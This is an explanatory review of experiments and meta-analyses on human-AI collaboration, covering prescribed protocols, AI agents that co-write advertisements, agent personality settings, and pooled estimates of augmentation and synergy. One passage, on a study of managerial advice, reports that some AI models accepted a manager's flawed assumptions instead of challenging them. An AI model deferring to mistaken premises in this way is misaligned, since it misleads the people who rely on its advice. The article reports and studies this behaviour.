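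People assigned to partnership training produced fewer documents with full marks. The protocol may have left them tired or frustrated, so the missing documents may not be a result of the training. The high scores may not be either, if only the more capable or motivated people stayed to finish. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because everyone who had the protocol also had the partnership training. According to the study's check for missing documents, the change in the share with full marks could be anything from a 10-point fall to a 31-point rise.

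People's beliefs about AI also became more positive during the partnership training, especially about exploring and experimenting with it. But these participants had started with lower opinions of AI than the control group, apparently because of the protocol. Farach and colleagues acknowledge that the change was probably a recovery from their bad experience with it.

The training is cheap and needs no coordination between colleagues, so a company could reasonably test it. The experiment does not show that training works better than changing the process, because the two interventions involved different tasks and one group received both.

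### What the result means for designing processes

If the protocol caused even half of the difference at Gap, then changing the process while keeping the AI the same substantially affected quality. That supports the view that process matters, but undermines the more hopeful view that researchers or managers can write down a good process in advance. Control pairs also had a process, but they chose it themselves and could change it when something went wrong.

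The Swedish screening procedure was also prescriptive, but it required less of its users. A computer did the sorting, and radiologists read much as they always had, without first having to find a colleague. The Gap protocol specified when and how people should talk and what the AI should do next, and one failed video call stopped the whole process.

Farach and colleagues advise companies to pilot such protocols before requiring them. Even a small pilot would have helped at Gap. If 27% of pairs fail to finish, a pilot with ten pairs has about a 96% chance of including at least one that fails, and the organisers could then ask what went wrong. Action design research, in which researchers revise a design while people use it, would also have caught the problem.

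A simpler prescribed step has given better results, though in a more artificial test. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had four AI models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, look for ambiguities in 30 business problems. For example, a manager might ask to reuse the strategy that worked "during the economic crisis" without saying whether she means 2008 or 2020. A human expert cleared up the ambiguities before the models made their recommendations.

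Clarification improved the advice on strategic, tactical and day-to-day problems, most of all in how well the advice respected the constraints of the problem. This is partly expected, because a model is unlikely to stay within a budget it hasn't been given. The evaluation was mostly automated, and it graded the advice rather than any decisions managers made with it. But clarification requires only one person to answer some questions, and it gives the AI her contextual information before it answers.

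The researchers also gave the models flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the mistaken assumptions, while others accepted them. Clarifying a request therefore doesn't protect a company from a manager who is clearly wrong, and the proposed procedure includes a separate check for such errors.

### When the AI also acts

In the experiments so far, the AI mostly responded to requests. An AI agent can also do the work itself, for example by editing a shared document while a person types in it. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) compared people who worked with such an agent to people who worked with another person.

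They randomly assigned 2,234 people to one of these arrangements and gave them 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could see the same workspace, send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. The agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, decided every ten seconds whether to act. Only a person could submit an advertisement.

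| | Two people | A person and an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Advertisements per person** | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| **Advertisements per team** | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| **Share of the text written by the partner** | 50% | 58% |

People working with an agent submitted 50% more advertisements per person than people working with another person, but two people together still produced more than one person with an agent. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent increased one person's output.

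People working with the AI agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner but made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages concerned the task, such as asking for a picture of someone at a desk, and fewer were social or emotional. They acted more like supervisors, although nobody had assigned them that role.

People also seemed to adjust how much they delegated as they learned what the agent could do. After someone praised its work, the agent wrote 6.6 percentage points more of the text over the next few minutes. Praise for a human partner had no significant effect of this kind.

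Independent raters scored the text of the human-AI teams' advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of the human pairs, but scored the images 0.14 points lower. The human-AI advertisements were also more alike, particularly when people had delegated more of the writing. This could be a drawback for a company that wants several different campaigns to choose from, even if each advertisement is well written. When the researchers ran a sample from both kinds of team on the social network X, the advertisements appeared about 4.9 million times, and the two kinds performed equally well overall.

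Ju and Aral also argue that businesslike communication makes human-AI teams more productive and improves their work. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effects of having an agent, because the experiment randomly assigned partners but not communication styles. People who give clear instructions may simply be better at making advertisements.

The figures also give little support to the claim about productivity. Among human pairs, going from no task-related messages to only task-related messages was associated with 4.19 fewer advertisements per person. For people working with an agent, the estimate was 4.69 higher, a net gain of only half an advertisement. The association with quality is stronger.

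A company can also change the agent's manner. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) analyses the 1,258 people who had worked with an agent. Ju and Aral had randomly instructed each agent to behave as if it were high or low on each of five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and had measured the same traits in the people.

The three largest effects of pairing people's personalities with those of AI agents were all harmful. Extraverted people produced worse advertisements with a conscientious agent (by 0.39 standard deviations), as did conscientious people with an agreeable agent (0.29) and neurotic people with a conscientious agent (0.26). The researchers tested many combinations of traits, and although they corrected for this, another experiment should confirm the results before a company matches agents to employees' personalities.

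In the chat logs for all three pairings, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and followed directions slightly more than an agent with a low setting on the same trait. The reason for the result may therefore have more to do with process than personality, since short instructions about the agent's manner may have changed how often anyone objected to a bad idea.

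## What the pooled experiments show

A result from one retailer or one group of radiologists may depend on the task, the AI or the people involved. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate the average effect and see where it is larger or smaller. In the two largest meta-analyses of human-AI collaboration, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Both also contain some evidence about process, which mostly favours dividing the work between the person and the AI but is too weak to show that a better process would close the gap.

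### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment may report the share of correct loan decisions and another the average error in estimating house prices. To compare such results, researchers divide each difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. The result, corrected for small samples, is called Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

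Suppose loan officers are right on 70% of applications alone and 76% with an AI, the AI alone is right on 80%, and the standard deviation is 12 points. Augmentation compares officers with the AI to officers alone, so g = (76 − 70)/12 = 0.50, a gain. Synergy compares officers with the AI to whichever is better alone, here the AI, so g = (76 − 80)/12 = −0.33, a loss.

The researchers then average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Many experiments produce several effects, for example by comparing three versions of an AI with the same unaided group. If that group happens to do badly, all three versions look better than they are, so the statistical model has to treat these effects as related.

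### The first large meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) calls the study the first large-scale meta-analysis of its kind.

| | Effects | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
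|---|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| **Decision tasks** | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| **Creation tasks** | 34 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| **AI better alone** | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| **Person better alone** | 121 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Both overall averages are statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.53 to 0.74 for augmentation and −0.39 to −0.07 for synergy. In decision tasks, people chose among options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006).

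Synergy is fairly common, even though the average effect is negative. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 results (44%), though some of these gains were no doubt small or due to luck.

### Who was better alone

Relative ability was the strongest predictor of synergy, but part of this pattern follows from the definitions. When the person is better than the AI, augmentation and synergy both compare the pair with the person alone, so they are the same measure. (The table gives 0.40 and 0.46 because the statistical model estimates each measure across all the data. Analysing only the 121 effects where the person was better gives 0.39 for both.) When the AI is better, synergy compares the pair with the AI alone, which is a higher standard. The AI helped people in both situations, and helped them more when it was better than they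 were.

The definitions can't explain the whole pattern, though. When the AI was better than the person, pairs did much worse than the AI alone, even though the person could have matched it by copying its answers. When the person was better, working with the AI improved their performance. If pairs had simply performed halfway between the person and the AI, synergy would have been negative in both cases.

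One possible reason, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave for the bird experiment, is that people who are good at a task also know when to disbelieve the AI. Another possible reason is that the person nearly always has the final say, which protects the judgement of a good decision-maker but lets a poor one overrule a good AI. Both reasons could hold, but only the second would lead an organisation to change who decides.

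### Generative AI, two years later

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different papers. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, augmentation was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and for these synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

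In the earlier data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, a possible sign of progress. The new result does not continue that trend, but the confidence intervals of the two analyses overlap, so it doesn't show that synergy has got worse either.

AI agents did most of the work on the new analysis, following a protocol that the researchers had registered in advance:

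1. The researchers assembled 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews.
2. An agent followed citations to and from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records.
3. A second agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403.
4. A third looked for the full texts and accepted 420 papers.
5. From these it extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, along with features of the task and the process.

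The cycle repeats on a schedule, so the estimates change as new papers appear. The figures here are from 26 October 2026.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction) in what they call a sanity check. An AI model from a different company also checked 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to about a tenth of all the papers could still contain them. Two AI models may also misread a paper in the same way.

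The choice of evidence is probably a bigger limitation than the agents' mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, and peer review is slow. The experiment with Boston consultants appeared in a journal in 2026 but used a model from April 2023. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation, possibly because small studies with dull results are less likely to be published, so the augmentation estimate of 0.53 may be too high. The synergy estimate comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments. Without eight outliers it shrinks to −0.20, which is still significant.

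### Does dividing the work help?

If process matters as much as the AI does, experiments with different processes should give different results. In 2024 there was little to compare, because only three experiments had assigned people and AI separate parts of the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Task | Division of work | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
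| **Assessing physiotherapy patients** | Therapists comment on the features the AI uses; the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| **Classifying images** | The AI keeps images on which it expects to be more confident than the person, and passes on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| **Summarising posts** | The AI writes a draft; a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

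The three experiments had an average synergy of 0.22, compared with −0.24 for all the others, but the confidence interval for the 0.22 runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Their augmentation was lower than in the others (0.16 against 0.64), and this estimate also has a wide interval.

In the two experiments that achieved synergy, the AI made at least some of the final decisions. In one, it made the final assessment of each patient, and in the other, it decided which images to keep. In the third experiment, people edited a draft that was worse than what they would have written themselves, and the edited version was also worse. Three experiments can't establish a rule, but letting the AI finish some of the work seems worth testing more often.

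The 2026 evidence is more favourable to the process claim. Vaccaro and colleagues found that division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). They counted any arrangement in which the human and the AI divided some of the work, such as by doing different sub-tasks, so the category may be broader than the one used in 2024. They also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. About one in twenty unrelated features will reach p = 0.05 by chance, so the synergy result, which has the higher p-value, is less secure.

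### Why the associations do not show cause

Researchers chose the process for each experiment to suit its task, participants and AI, rather than at random. Any of those three factors, instead of the process, could therefore explain a better result.

For example, the 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, gain less from AI than other participants. Suppose AI improves crowdworkers' results by 0.3 and other participants' by 0.7, and dividing the work makes no difference. If 80% of the experiments with divided work use other participants, the average improvement in those experiments is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If 20% of the experiments without divided work use them, the average there is 0.38. Divided work would then appear to produce much larger gains only because fewer of those experiments used crowdworkers.

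The same caution applies to explanations. In the 2024 analysis, they made no detectable difference (synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without). In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with more augmentation (p = 0.002). This may be because language models give more useful explanations than older systems did, or because their explanations make people follow the AI more often. Kim and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, which raises augmentation whenever the AI is better than the person. Following the AI more often in this way would not produce synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues report the association only for augmentation.

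A fairer test changes the explanation or the procedure and keeps everything else the same. Berger and colleagues come close because four of their datasets included people who received explained advice, in 16 versions overall. Having a second person break ties was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved hotel reviews, on which people alone did little better than guessing. For expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice, while tie-breaking improved it by three percentage points. This is better evidence for changing the process than either meta-analysis provides, though it comes from recombined judgements and the procedure needs extra staff.

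Combining judgements without discussion often produces synergy. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only people or only AI models, because people and AI made different errors. People can therefore add something to AI judgements, and the disappointing averages may arise because having a person see the AI's answer and then decide is a poor way to combine the two.

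*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a pooled analysis of 52 studies, also suggests that order matters. It found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together, the less cautious order, than when they judged the case first. Similarly, the veterinary radiologists who had to answer first made little use of the AI. Here too the comparison of orders is mostly between different studies, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The analysis also found that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

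### People who never find out if they were right

The main objection to the poor average result is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session, 30 questions and no practice. Only 10 of the papers included a version in which participants were told the right answers, usually after each question.

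This outcome feedback could help people learn where the AI is reliable and where they themselves are. Such feedback is part of the collaboration process, so the reply also supports the claim that researchers have neglected process. The table gives average synergy with 95% intervals.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All experiments** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
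| **Experiments with AI explanations** | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback made a difference is weak. It is stronger where the AI explained its answers, and in experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened.

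That is plausible, but only four papers combined feedback with explanations. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with reviews and logic questions, explanations themselves brought no significant overall benefit. People and the AI were also about equally good at those tasks, which makes synergy easier to achieve. To check for such differences, Berger and colleagues added other features of the experiments to their analysis one at a time. The direction of the effect never changed, but with so few papers, this check can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of the experiments' other unusual features.

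None of the ten papers randomly varied feedback. Fügener and colleagues did so in an experiment on delegating images to an AI, and found that feedback made no difference. Berger and colleagues, however, examined three datasets that recorded each answer in order, and found that people learned to follow the better AI only when something in the task indicated when it would be right. Most papers report only an average over the whole session, which mixes early mistakes with later skill, so the benefit of learning could be larger than the table suggests.

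Feedback is much harder to add at work than in an online experiment, because lenders and child-welfare hotlines, for example, often see the outcome of only the option they chose. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback. If they are right about the value of feedback, it will help most with decisions whose outcomes are soon known, such as pricing or stocking.

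### Stronger AI and the human final decision

As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the average human-AI pair may fall further behind the AI alone even if people use it no worse than before. In the 2024 data, the AI was better than people in about two-thirds of the results. Weighting the estimates for results where the AI was better (−0.54) and where people were better (0.46) by their shares gives 0.67 × (−0.54) + 0.33 × 0.46 = −0.21, close to the measured average. If the AI had been better in 90% of the results, the same calculation would give −0.44. This is only an illustration, because stronger AI could also change the two estimates.

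*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes from the same meta-analysis that, where AI is already better than people at decisions with checkable answers, human involvement has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. The finding that human involvement made results worse follows from the data. The exception for deliberate design is a reasonable hope, but it is supported only by the handful of studies described above.

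Amin and colleagues show why a more accurate AI doesn't necessarily improve the performance of a human-AI pair. In their model, a person's gain from AI equals the value it adds to her own knowledge, minus the loss from misusing it. An AI can become more accurate by getting better at things she already knows, which helps her little, while her losses from correlation neglect may stay the same or grow. They conclude that people have to learn to use AI better if pairs are to keep outperforming AI alone for longer.

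In their review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone. In another recent review, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, AI alone detected 89% of patients with fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%, with similar false-alarm rates. This looks like augmentation without synergy, but only three studies tested readers with AI, and the three detection rates do not all come from the same scans.

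So where an AI is clearly better and the answers can be checked, asking a person to approve every case will probably lower average accuracy. An organisation could let the AI decide most cases and give a person the cases where the person is likely to do better, as in the image experiment. But it would first have to measure who is better in its own work, because by Berger and colleagues' count, all 370 effects in the 2024 analysis came from laboratory or online experiments. Participants in such experiments rarely know anything about a case that the AI doesn't, whereas a loan officer or a call screener often does.

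### What accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so preventing a rare but very serious error raises the score no more than preventing a minor one. A referee raised this objection to the first version of the 2024 paper, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Vaccaro and colleagues responded by reporting augmentation separately and recommending measures that account for how serious different errors are.

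Taking the cost of errors into account can change whether the AI does better alone or with a person. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions an AI makes 20 ordinary errors costing €1,000 each and two disastrous ones costing €100,000 each. When a person reviews its work, the pair makes 40 ordinary errors and one disastrous one. The AI alone is more accurate (97.8% against 95.9%), but its errors cost €220,000, while the pair's cost €140,000.

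This assumes that the reviewer catches one of the two disasters, and the pooled experiments provide little evidence on whether people would. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, only about 3% of participants who answer 30 questions will see it. To test the referee's argument, experiments would have to include such errors deliberately, but rarely enough that participants don't come to expect them.

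Pooling also treats different kinds of performance as interchangeable. A gain of 0.5 in speed counts the same as a gain of 0.5 in accuracy or creativity, although a hospital would not value them equally. A single quality score can also hide errors. Wang and colleagues found that language models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but about 26% to 36% of that documentation still contained factual errors.

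Single-session experiments also cannot show whether people keep their skills, because one session is too short for anyone to lose a skill or gain much of one. These experiments produced 332 of the 370 effects in the 2024 data. Turchi and colleagues want evaluations to cover whether people keep developing their abilities, along with their wellbeing and the fairness of the decisions.
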